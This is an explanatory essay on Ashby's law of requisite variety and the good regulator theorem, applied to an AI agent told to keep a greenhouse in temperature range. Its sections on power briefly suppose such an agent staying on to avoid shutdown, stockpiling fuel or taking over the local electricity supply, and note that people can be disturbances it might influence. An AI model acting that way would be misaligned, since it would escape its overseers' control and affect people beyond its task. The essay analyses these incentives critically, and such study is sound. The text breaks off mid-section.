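# Requisite variety, the good regulator theorem and AI agents with maintenance goals

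## Regulation, disturbances and maintenance goals

Cybernetics is the study of regulation and control in machines and living things. Much of it concerns how to hold something steady despite outside disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room and the body does with its own. Engineers now give this kind of task to AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Suppose a grower tells an agent only to keep a greenhouse between 18 and 24 °C, with no end date. Does this seemingly modest goal still give the agent reasons to understand, and then control, more and more of its surroundings?

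In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved the law of requisite variety: a regulator needs enough different responses to offset the different disturbances it meets. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Read loosely, the two results suggest that an agent with a maintenance goal might need more and more knowledge and capacity, with no clear limit. We need exact terms to check whether the proofs support that reading.

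The developer Martin DeVido has already built something close to the greenhouse. *Claude is growing a tomato plant* describes how he gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, control of a tomato plant called Sol. About every 30 minutes, the model checked temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture, then decided whether to run the grow light, heat mat, fan or water pump. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the listing for a talk by DeVido, reports that Sol survived for 100 days without human intervention and mentions a crash on day 30. This is a talk announcement about one plant, with no second plant on a timer and a thermostat for comparison, so it is evidence that people now set such goals, but not strong evidence of how well agents meet them.

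### The parts of a regulation task

The *regulator* is the part of a system that acts to keep an outcome within a target set despite disturbances. In the greenhouse, it is the agent together with the heater, vents and shades it operates. The *target set* contains the outcomes that count as success, here every temperature from 18 to 24 °C. A *disturbance* is anything outside the regulator's choice that would move the outcome if the regulator did nothing, such as a night frost, the midday sun or a visitor who leaves the door open. People can therefore be disturbances too, which will matter once the agent can influence them.

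A *buffer* is a passive feature that absorbs disturbances without any choice by the regulator. Double glazing is a buffer, and so are barrels of water that soak up heat by day and release it after dark. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of bites and blows from any direction to almost nothing, with a fencer, who wears no armour and has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. He counted both shell and skill as regulation. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives buffering its own term. This distinction is useful because better glazing lowers the demands on the agent without making the agent more capable.

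The greenhouse task also has an *indefinite horizon*, meaning that it has no fixed end date and success matters at every later time. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its definition of regulation. It calls the target set the "good set" (in its thermostat example, room temperatures between 19 and 25 °C). An agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of joint states of agent and environment, all inside the good set, that the pair never leaves once it enters. Under this strict definition, keeping a greenhouse in range for forty years before it freezes is not enough to make a controller a good regulator.

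Failures also differ in whether the system can return to the target set. Half an hour at 17 °C is a *recoverable excursion*, whereas a frost that wrecks the only heater causes a *permanent failure* if the agent cannot repair or replace it.

### Essential variables and the homeostat

Ashby approached regulation through survival. A mouse that meets a cat can end up in many states, alive in some and dead in others. Surviving means staying in the living states whatever the cat does. Ashby identified those states by *essential variables*, such as blood volume or body temperature, which an organism must keep within physiological limits to live. Natural selection then favours genes that put a regulator, such as a shell or a brain, between the dangers of the world and the essential variables.

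He also built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. According to the British Library (2016), it first appears in his notebooks on 19 November 1946 and consisted of four identical linked units made from military surplus parts. The University of Illinois Archives date its successful test to March 1948. An experimenter would push a critical variable away from its proper value. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine then changed its own structure step by step until its behaviour held the variable within limits. Ashby called this capacity ultrastability.

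That procedure doesn't require a forecast. The homeostat altered itself because it had no way to act on the experimenter who disturbed it. An agent that can affect more of its environment could act on the source of the disturbance.

The greenhouse agent also differs from an organism, whose essential variables are its own and which dies if it fails to regulate them. The agent's target lies outside it, and 10 °C does it no harm. Any reason it has to keep itself running must come from its goal, since it cannot work the heater when switched off. Virgo and colleagues' definition covers both cases, since their good set may contain states of the agent, of the environment, or of the two together. They add that the good set comes from an observer, such as a robot's designer, and is not a physical property of the machine.

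### Variety, entropy and mutual information

*Variety* is the number of distinguishable states a thing can take, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. If the heater, the vent and the shade each have two settings, the regulator has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible actions, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Constraints reduce variety. In Ashby's example, a traffic light's three lamps could show eight patterns but in practice show four, or 2 bits.

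Counting treats a once-a-century storm and an ordinary frost alike. *Entropy*, the measure due to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, takes account of how often each state occurs. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the states, where p is the probability of each. Say that nights at the greenhouse are mild half the time, cold a quarter of the time, and windy or freezing an eighth of the time each. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1¾ bits, against 2 bits if all four kinds were equally common. (The probabilities are those of a four-letter source that *An Introduction to Cybernetics* takes from Shannon.)

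*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose frost comes on half of all nights, and a sensor predicts it with an error rate of 1% in either direction. Frost and forecast together have an entropy of 1.081 bits, and the forecast alone has 1 bit, so 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the frost remain once the agent has the forecast. Without the forecast the uncertainty was 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.919 bits. Ashby works through the same figures for a noisy line and warns against using the error rate as a measure of lost information. If someone cut the line and the recipient guessed by tossing a coin, half the guesses would be right even though no information had arrived.

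Ashby used these measures to describe regulation as blocking information about disturbances from reaching the regulated variable. He imagined choosing between two water-baths after testing both for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record doesn't reveal what heat or cold reached it. Similarly, an air-conditioner is failing if someone in a room with drawn blinds can tell from the warmth that the day outside is getting hotter. The regulator itself still needs information about the disturbance. A fencer has to see a thrust coming to parry it, but if the parrying succeeds, the fencer's blood volume shows no trace of the duel.

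Passing this test is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. A greenhouse stuck at 40 °C also gives no clue to the weather, which is why Ashby asked for both a narrow range and the right one. An agent that keeps the air at 19 °C on cold nights and 23 °C on hot days has succeeded, even though someone could infer the weather from a thermometer.

### Maintenance goals, reactive and proactive

A *maintenance goal* is a goal of keeping a condition true over time. An achievement goal is a goal of making the condition true once, so an agent told to warm the greenhouse to 20 °C by Friday can stop on Friday. A maximization goal is a goal of getting as much of something as possible. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits the example to the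 philosopher Nick Bostrom. At any one moment, the goal of keeping the greenhouse warm resembles an achievement goal, since 21 °C fully satisfies it and 30 °C is a failure. Over time it is more like a maximization goal, because the agent has to keep the greenhouse warm every night and is never finished.

Programmers of software agents have worked with maintenance goals for decades. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk observe in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework* that the literature typically covers achievement goals and only sometimes maintenance goals, and they propose a combined "achieve and maintain" type. A greenhouse that starts the season at 5 °C would need the combined type, because it must first be warmed to its target temperature and then kept there.

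Most of this work uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which a program keeps explicit stores of beliefs, goals and plans. In *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues define a maintenance goal by six parts: the condition itself, a method of prediction, a recovery goal, a preventative goal, a success condition and a failure condition. A *reactive* maintenance goal triggers the recovery goal once the agent believes the condition is false. A *proactive* one triggers the preventative goal as soon as the agent predicts that the condition will become false. Thangarajah and colleagues credit this treatment to Duff, Harland and Thangarajah's *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (2006). In the greenhouse, the reactive agent turns on the heater at 17.9 °C, while the proactive agent predicts a frost and starts heating at dusk. Because it has a success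 condition, a maintenance goal need not last for ever. An instruction to hold the temperature until the harvest, for example, lapses at the harvest.

*Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) describes a Mars rover that has to keep its battery at 30 per cent or more. The rover can stop and recharge after the level has dropped too far, or it can drive more slowly and skip some of its science beforehand. Recharging uses computer memory, so the paper suggests a second maintenance goal of keeping enough memory free. This is a mild example of how one maintenance goal can lead to others, since the battery goal gives a reason to maintain anything that recharging depends on, including things other than memory.

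Whether an agent counts as reactive or proactive depends on where the designer sets the condition. Strictly, a reactive agent acts only after its goal has been violated. Designers get round this by building in a margin. For example, a rover that reacts when its battery falls to 30 per cent can still avoid being stranded. Where the margin is thin and failure is permanent, reacting is too late, and the agent has to predict. This is the simplest argument that some maintenance tasks require some sort of model.

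In practice, prediction was rare. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) reports that almost all BDI platforms, including JACK, Jason and Jadex, supported only *reactive* goals. By contrast, with agents built on language models, a user states the objective in ordinary language, as Tarsney describes, and the model works out the plan. The grower who asks for 18 to 24 °C has not chosen between reaction and prediction, so the agent may do either.

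### Power

*Power* here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, for example through resources, options and freedom from interference. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give it a formula. Let R be a goal, written as a reward for each state of the world, let V*(s) be the most discounted reward that an agent with that goal could collect from state s onwards, and let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step into the future shrinks a reward. Then

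Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot control, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward of every state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power ½. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power ⅔, because the agent can pick the better one.

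An action *seeks power* relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. An agent therefore seeks power, relative to shutting down, merely by staying on and keeping some options open. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments most goals reward such actions, but whether maintenance goals are among them needs a separate argument.

Control of one variable is also narrower than power. An agent has a *control incentive* when its goal gives it a reason to influence a variable that affects success. The greenhouse agent has a control incentive for the glazing, but thicker glass would help it with hardly any other goal, whereas a large bank balance would help with nearly any goal.

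### Requirement, incentive and behaviour

Discussions of upkeep and power often run together three questions that need different evidence.

The theorems of cybernetics are attempts to state what successful maintenance requires of any regulator, whether it is a language model or the metal strip in a thermostat. The requirements depend on the disturbances, the buffers and the target set.

To work out what the goal gives the agent *reason* to do, we take the goal and the available options as given and ask which actions would serve the goal better. Turner and colleagues prove theorems of this sort about optimal policies, the best possible ways of acting for a given reward, and leave learned policies to future work.

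What a trained system does depends on what its training instilled and what it can work out. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), devotes a chapter to the step from optimal policies to learned ones. Even when we know an agent has an incentive to seek power, its behavior can be hard to predict. Tarsney argues that we often can't rank an agent's options by power unless we already know something about its final goals, and that the incentive is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A greenhouse controller has little chance of gaining such power.

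*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the claim that agents will pursue power does not specify how much power they will pursue. Most people work for money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The greenhouse agent's behaviour might likewise range from ordering a spare heater to taking over the local electricity supply, and evidence that it would do the first is weak evidence that it would do the second.

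The answers can differ from one another in several ways. A lightly insulated greenhouse in a harsh climate may require forecasts that the agent never learns to make, so the plants die. In a well-insulated greenhouse, the agent may have a slight incentive to stockpile fuel but, like an ordinary thermostat, not act on it. An agent whose training rewarded stockpiling may keep doing it in a greenhouse where the spare fuel makes no difference.

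## The law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can achieve, however intelligent it is. Ashby derived it from a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, D, represents the disturbance and picks a row. The other, R, represents the regulator and picks a column after seeing D's choice. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. Ashby's first example favours R more than most tables do. It has three rows and three columns, and every row contains the outcomes a, b and c in some order, so R can always force any of the three.

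### Counting outcomes

Suppose the greenhouse has twelve kinds of night, with unheated dawn temperatures of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 21 °C. The heater has four settings, which add 0, 3, 6 or 9 °C. Each cell below gives the resulting dawn temperature, and bold marks one strategy for the agent.

| Unheated dawn temperature (°C) | +0 | +3 | +6 | +9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 16 | **19** |
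| 11 | 11 | 14 | 17 | **20** |
| 12 | 12 | 15 | 18 | **21** |
| 13 | 13 | 16 | **19** | 22 |
| 14 | 14 | 17 | **20** | 23 |
| 15 | 15 | 18 | **21** | 24 |
| 16 | 16 | **19** | 22 | 25 |
| 17 | 17 | **20** | 23 | 26 |
| 18 | 18 | **21** | 24 | 27 |
| 19 | **19** | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| 20 | **20** | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| 21 | **21** | 24 | 27 | 30 |

Ashby first proved the law for tables like this one, in which no outcome occurs twice in the same column. He set aside tables with repeats because they make R's game too easy. If two disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, R doesn't need to tell them apart.

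How few different dawn temperatures can the agent manage? Take any one temperature, say 20 °C. It occurs at most once in each column, and there are four columns, so the agent can produce it on at most four kinds of night. The same is true of every other temperature. To cover twelve kinds of night, the agent therefore needs at least three temperatures, and the strategy in bold achieves this minimum with 19, 20 and 21 °C. In general, let |D| be the number of disturbances, |R| the number of responses and |E| the number of different outcomes that occur. Each outcome covers at most |R| disturbances, so |D| ≤ |R| × |E|, and hence

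|E| ≥ |D| / |R|.

The agent would need twelve responses to hold the greenhouse at a single temperature. When variety is measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Here the minimum is log₂ 12 − log₂ 4 = 3.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits, or log₂ 3. Ashby summarized this as "variety can destroy variety".

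### The entropy form

The law also has an entropy form, which takes account of how much the agent knows when it sets the heater. Let H(D) be the entropy of the disturbance, H(E) the entropy of the outcome, and I(D;R) the mutual information between disturbance and response. A vertical bar means "given", so H(E|R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, for someone who knows the response. Then

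H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

The proof takes one step for each sign.

1. H(E) ≥ H(E|R), because knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain.
2. H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), on the condition that no outcome occurs twice in a column. Someone who knows that the heater was on +9 and reads 20 °C on the thermometer can look down that column and work out that the unheated temperature would have been 11 °C. Given the response, the outcome reveals the disturbance, so it must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance.
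3. H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R), by the definition of mutual information.

If the twelve kinds of night are equally common, H(D) is 3.58 bits. The response cannot share more information with the weather than its own entropy, which is at most 2 bits for four settings. The entropy of the outcome is therefore at least 1.58 bits. The strategy in bold achieves this minimum because it produces three temperatures equally often.

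Ashby's own proof assumes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) directly and derives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) point out in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* that this is the same bound, because H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information. They also note that control theorists later derived the result independently. For a given H(R), the bound is lowest when H(R|D) is zero, that is, when the disturbance completely determines the response.

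Variety unrelated to the disturbance doesn't help regulation. A heater that switches at random among its four settings has 2 bits of entropy, but its setting carries no information about the weather, so the entropy of the dawn temperature is still at least 3.58 bits. In Ashby's game, R knows D's move before replying, but an agent that has to set the heater at dusk may know less. If its forecast distinguishes only the six colder kinds of night from the six warmer ones, it has 1 bit of information and cannot reduce the entropy of the dawn temperature below 2.58 bits, however many settings the heater has.

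The entropy form can also give too little weight to a rare but serious disturbance. Suppose a thirteenth kind of night, a storm, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It adds only about a thousandth of a bit to H(D), but it adds a whole row to the table, and the agent could fail permanently if it has no response to it. Girolami and colleagues explain that equating variety with Shannon's entropy assumes many independent repetitions of the same process, and that one-off or correlated events require Ashby's original form. Counting disturbances is therefore often safer when one bad night can end a maintenance goal.

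### Regulation as a correction channel

Ashby recounts in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) that he found the law before realising it was related to a theorem of Shannon's. Shannon's theorem is about correcting errors in a noisy message. For example, the frost forecast with a 1% error rate left 0.081 bits of uncertainty about each night. An observer who knew both the forecast and the truth could send corrections along a second channel. To remove practically all the errors, that channel would need a capacity of at least 0.081 bits a night, or about 30 bits a year.

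In Ashby's comparison, the disturbance corresponds to the noise and the regulator to the correction channel. The message is a constant, such as a steady temperature, so it has zero entropy. He concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

This channel runs from the disturbance through the regulator to the thing it regulates, and a restriction anywhere along it limits the whole channel. Ashby gives the examples of a driver who can't see through a wet windscreen and a ship with a stuck rudder. In one of his exercises, a general has both problems. He faces ten enemy divisions whose manoeuvres have a combined variety of 10 million bits a day. His signallers can bring him 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. He receives too little intelligence for complete regulation, and even with perfect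 intelligence he could not give orders fast enough.

Shannon also proved that a correction channel with enough capacity is sufficient, since whoever corrects the message can replace any wrong symbol with the right one. The same is not true of a regulator with enough variety, because it has to choose from the outcomes in its row, which may not include the right one.

### Buffers

Buffers such as double glazing produce just the repeats that the first version of the law excludes, because they make different disturbances end in the same outcome. Ashby therefore extended the law to tables in which each outcome occurs k times in a column. The argument also works if k is the largest number of repeats. An outcome that occurs up to k times in each of |R| columns can cover up to k|R| disturbances, and so

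|E| ≥ |D| / (k|R|).

In bits, the buffer subtracts a further log₂ k from the bound.

Suppose the grower installs barrels of water that even out small differences between nights. In this simplified example, nights that used to end at 10, 11 or 12 °C now all end at 11 °C. The next three kinds of night all end at 14 °C, the three after that at 17 °C and the warmest three at 20 °C. Three disturbances now share each outcome within a column, so k = 3 and the bound falls to 12/(3 × 4) = 1. The agent can reach this bound with the same four responses. It adds 9 °C on the coldest group of nights, 6 °C on the next, 3 °C on the next and nothing on the warmest, so every night ends at 20 °C. In bits, the bound is 3.58 − 1.58 − 2 = 0.

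The bound depends on k and |R| only through their product, so a buffer can replace responses. To hold one temperature without the barrels, the agent needs twelve settings and a forecast that distinguishes all twelve kinds of night. With the barrels added to the building, the agent has to know less, and needs only four settings and 2 bits of information from the forecast.

### Enough variety can still fail

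The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for success. If the heater is replaced with a weaker one whose four settings add 0, 1, 2 or 3 °C, the table still has twelve rows and four columns, no column contains a repeat, and the agent can still reduce the outcomes to three. But those outcomes are 13, 17 and 21 °C, and on the five coldest kinds of night no setting reaches the 18 °C the grower asked for. Even a thousand settings between 0 and 3 °C would not help on those nights, because the heater still could not add more than 3 °C.

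*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a heater too weak to warm a room in a blizzard as an example of a system without requisite variety. In Ashby's terms this is a mistake, since the heater may have plenty of variety and still not give out enough heat. The paper's distinction between what a system *can* do and what it *will* do is closer to the theorem, because responses that the regulator never matches to the disturbance don't lower the bound on the variety of outcomes.

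The blizzard does point to something the law leaves out, the scale of a disturbance. A draught and a collapsed roof each take up one row, although only a very large response could make up for the roof. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticises the law for this omission and calls for a version that accounts for scale.

If the regulator R sees the disturbance before it acts, it can always succeed if and only if every row contains at least one outcome in the target set. Ashby illustrated this with a table of five rows and four columns. The outcome a appears in every row, so R can always force it. The outcome b is missing from some rows, so R cannot always get it, and c appears nowhere, so R never can. The table's dimensions are the same for all three targets, so they do not by themselves determine whether R will succeed.

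### Differences that matter to the target

*Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's later papers, says that many references to the law have little connection with what he wrote or distort it altogether. A frequent distortion is the claim that a controller must be as complex as its environment. The *Law of Requisite Variety* entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary says the regulator must have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) says the regulator's output must have at least as much variety as the regulated system's input. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to agents built on large AI models, says a regulator with a smaller state space than its environment cannot neutralise all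 disturbances. Both papers also give a formal statement close to Ashby's, but their explanations claim more than he proved.

Ashby's table has a column for each response, so a regulator's variety is measured by counting its possible responses, not its internal states. A language model has an enormous number of internal states, but if it can affect the greenhouse only through a heater with four settings, it has 2 bits of variety as a regulator.

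Counting every state of the environment is also an error. In Ashby's example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in exposure and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings. But if twenty people stand in turn on the same spot in the same light, one setting is enough, however different the people are. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) includes this in its version of the law by treating environmental states that don't require different behaviour as a single state.

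A wide target set reduces the requirement further. The grower asked for 18 to 24 °C, which is seven outcomes in whole degrees, so the law requires at least 12/7 responses, which rounds up to two. In this table, two are enough. If the agent adds 9 °C on the six colder kinds of night and 3 °C on the six warmer kinds, every night will end between 19 and 24 °C. To choose between these responses, it needs only the crude one-bit forecast. (The entropy form gives a minimum of log₂ 12 − log₂ 7 = 0.78 bits.) The world outside the greenhouse has far more than twelve states, but differences between states that do not affect the dawn temperature do not make the task harder.

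Principia Cybernetica Web's longer article on the law also rejects the claim that the regulator must have as much variety as the disturbances, because this ignores buffering. Its example is a bacterium that has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its rate of random movement, but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the legal oversight of AI agents, words the law more carefully, saying that the regulator has to match the variety "that must be compensated". It argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of control for a group of agents whose behaviour keeps varying, because the audit acts only once. It presents this as a qualitative application of the law, not a proof.

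Maintenance goals can still be difficult. Ashby allowed a target to have several conditions. A thermostat might have to keep the temperature between 36 and 37 °C most of the time and also return it to that range within a minute if something displaces it by 10 °C. Disturbances can have several components too. If the grower asks for healthy plants instead of a range of temperatures, humidity also matters, and twelve kinds of night combined with three levels of humidity make 36 rows. Pests and diseases would add more. The variety the agent needs therefore depends heavily on how broadly the grower words the goal.

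The law doesn't show, without a further premise, that more variety is always better. More information makes a narrower range of outcomes possible, but the greenhouse agent already keeps every night within the range it was given, so a better forecast would not make it more successful at the task in the table. Principia Cybernetica Web nevertheless recommends maximising a system's internal variety, because the variety of disturbances it might meet is unlimited. Ashby came close to this view when he argued that an organism should take in as much information as it can use against disturbances, which was his explanation of why higher animals have sensitive skins and explore out of curiosity. Spare capacity might still be worth having in case of a disturbance that nobody listed, but that depends on how likely such a disturbance is and what resources the capacity would take.

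### A table fixed in advance

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and objects to treating it as an empirical truth. Ashby had already acknowledged that the law does not depend on experiment. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, which no new machine could disprove. Experiments can only supply the tables to which the law is applied.

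Ashby was less careful when he applied the law to politics. He claimed that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of his power to regulate it, was only one man-power, but he gave no table of the disturbances Germany faced or of what Hitler's orders could do about them. The figure also depends on treating Hitler alone as the regulator. Including his subordinates would make the regulator's capacity much larger.

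Dewhurst also warns that people who treat the law as an empirical truth may overlook options when they design a controller. Some of the most important options change the table itself. In the game, D can choose only from the existing rows and R only from the existing columns. Ashby acknowledged that outside the game, the environment "cannot just be abolished, but can usually be manipulated". An agent might order a second heater, which adds columns, or lock the door against visitors, which removes rows. The law applies both before and after such a change, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one table to the other.

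A larger table can include ordering a heater as one of the responses. Ashby redrew his own tables in a similar way, counting electrical noise or an unknown starting state as part of the disturbance. The larger table has its own bound, but someone still has to decide which actions to include and find out what each would do.

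## The good regulator theorem and what its proof shows

The law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how many responses a regulator needs and how closely they must follow the disturbance. It doesn't settle whether the regulator also needs a model of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved that the regulator does need one. Designers were already modeling the air traffic around New York and the hormones of pregnant sheep, but they regarded modeling as one method among several. Conant and Ashby concluded that it was compulsory, and that a successful and efficient brain must model its environment too.

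Many writers have since taken the title literally, although the proof supports a much weaker conclusion. Thobani gives examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. One is a 2013 paper by Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada, which cites the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models, meaning representations that can simulate possible futures. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem supports claims of machine consciousness, but still accepts that regulation requires an internal model.

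### Four variables and a measure of success

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with four variables. D is the disturbance, R is what the regulator does, S is the state of the rest of the system and Z is the outcome. In their example, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. D includes the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the hunter's posture. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. A function ψ gives the outcome for every combination of action and state, so Z = ψ(R, S).

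They define a good regulator as one that brings the outcome into a set G of good outcomes (the target set) whatever the disturbance. They also mention two other criteria, a small root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the deviations, and a low entropy H(Z). They choose entropy because it also works for outcomes that can be classified but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawl. From then on, successful regulation means making H(Z) as small as possible, and the proof doesn't use G.

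According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from the system's states to its own actions, R = h(S). A regulator is optimal if it achieves the lowest possible H(Z), and a mapping assigns exactly one action to each state. The proof assumes that each state has a fixed probability, that the regulator's behaviour consists of a probability for each action in each state, and that the action and state together determine the outcome. It also assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

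### Removing the randomness

Suppose the greenhouse has a rotating cowl on its roof that can face four directions, numbered 0 to 3. It starts each night at 0, the wind turns it through S quarter-turns, and in the morning the agent turns it through R more. It ends up facing Z = (S + R) mod 4, where "mod 4" means the count goes back to 0 after 3. The four values of S are equally likely. If the agent always returns the cowl to 0, H(Z) is zero.

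Now suppose that when the wind has turned the cowl by three quarter-turns, the agent tosses a coin. On heads, it adds one quarter-turn and the cowl faces 0. On tails, it adds two and the cowl faces 1. Overall, the cowl faces 0 with probability 7/8 and 1 with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. The agent can reduce the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more likely. If it adds one quarter-turn three times out of four, the probabilities become 15/16 and 1/16 and the entropy falls to 0.34 bits. If it always adds one, the entropy is zero.

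Conant and Ashby's lemma generalizes this. If an optimal regulator takes more than one action in the same state, all those actions must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could take one action slightly more often and the other slightly less, moving probability from the outcome that is less likely overall to the one that is more likely (or in either direction if they are equally likely). That would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal.

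Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, explains why such a shift lowers the entropy however many other outcomes there are. Let q = p₁ + p₂, and let b(x) be the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities x and 1 − x. Then

H(Z) = b(q) + q × b(p₁/q) + (1 − q) × H(rest),

where H(rest) is the entropy of the outcome when it is neither of these two. Moving probability between the two doesn't change q, so only the middle term changes. Since b is highest at ½ and falls towards either end, making the pair more unequal makes the total smaller.

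The second step of the proof removes randomness that makes no difference. An optimal regulator might choose at random between two identical heaters, because both lead to the same dawn temperature. It could always use the first heater without changing H(Z). Once the regulator has only one action for each state, its behaviour is a mapping, and Conant and Ashby call it the simplest optimal regulator.

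As they point out, a designer who wants the lowest entropy therefore only has to search among mappings. With twelve kinds of night and four heater settings, there are 4¹² mappings, or about 17 million, whereas there are infinitely many ways to choose settings at random. If the climate around the greenhouse changes slowly, the theorem still holds over any period in which the probabilities of the states are nearly constant, though the best mapping may change from one period to the next. These results concern how a regulator's actions depend on the state, not what is inside the regulator.

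### One mapping that tracks the system and one that ignores it

To keep the cowl facing a constant direction c, the agent must turn it by R = (c − S) mod 4. The action differs for each state, so anyone who sees how far the agent turned the cowl can work out how far the wind had turned it. The action therefore carries all 2 bits of information about S, and calling the mapping a model is at least understandable.

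The same example violates the assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The agent can choose any of four values of c, and each gives zero entropy with the cowl facing a different way. Conant and Ashby wrote that allowing for this would complicate the proof without essentially changing it, and Wentworth (2021) takes the same view in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. They seem to be right, because the lemma deals with one optimal regulator at a time. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of the four resulting mappings over the others. If the greenhouse vents properly only when the cowl faces 0, three of them keep it facing the wrong way every day.

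Multiplication gives a very different result. Let S be the water pressure in the mains, from 0 to 3, let R be the setting of a valve, also from 0 to 3, and let the flow of water to the plants be Z = S × R. If the agent leaves the valve shut (R = 0), the plants die, but the flow is always zero and so H(Z) is zero too. No other steady flow is possible, because on days without pressure the flow is zero at any setting. The optimal distribution is therefore unique, as the proof assumes. The "model" is the constant mapping h(S) = 0, which holds no information about the pressure, and the agent can follow it without a pressure gauge.

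Conant and Ashby's test for the "simplest" regulator is only that its mapping involves no randomness. On days without pressure, the agent could open the valve fully and the flow would still be zero. A mapping that opens the valve on those days and shuts it on all others passes the test, even though it makes the agent react to the pressure for no reason. Thobani adds that a regulator without noise may take more work to design than one with some noise.

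### "Every" good regulator

The theorem applies only to the simplest optimal regulators, although the title refers to every good regulator. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters is a counterexample to the title, since it may do as well as any regulator could, but its action is not a function of the state. Thobani concludes that the proof establishes only that if a system has a good regulator, it has *some* good regulator whose actions are a function of the state.

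Conant and Ashby conceded much the same in their first comment on the theorem, writing that the optimal regulators which are not models are "all unnecessarily complex". In their closing discussion they included this only as a qualification in brackets, and they ended by saying that there can no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment.

The paper is hard to read, which may be why more people know its title than its concession. A commenter on Wentworth's post quotes John Baez, a mathematical physicist who tried to work through the paper in 2016. Baez got stuck on its nonstandard notation and unclear hypotheses, and instead stated his own guess at the core of the theorem. Harwood reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations, but found no explanation of the theorem in a non-exhaustive search of control theory textbooks.

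### Seeing the state directly

Wentworth's main technical objection is that Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator observe the state S directly when choosing its action. Normally, a regulator has to choose based on some information X, such as a sensor reading. A regulator that can observe S directly hardly needs to reconstruct it. It could copy S as its output, and Wentworth notes that this would count as a "model" however complex the system was.

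In Conant and Ashby's defense, he adds that the proof works for a regulator that sees only X if X determines S exactly, and he thinks this is what they intended. For example, the greenhouse agent might record the wind all night instead of looking at the cowl, provided that the record determines how far the cowl has turned. Its action would still have to be a function of S.

Even so, this shows only that the agent behaves *as if* it first worked out S and then chose an action. An agent that looked up its action in a table covering every possible wind record would behave the same way without working out S. If X leaves some doubt about S, as a frost forecast does, the original theorem doesn't apply, though Wentworth proves a modified version that does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which proposes a definition of a "world model", treats Conant and Ashby's idea as an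 important reference point but describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

### A mapping as a model

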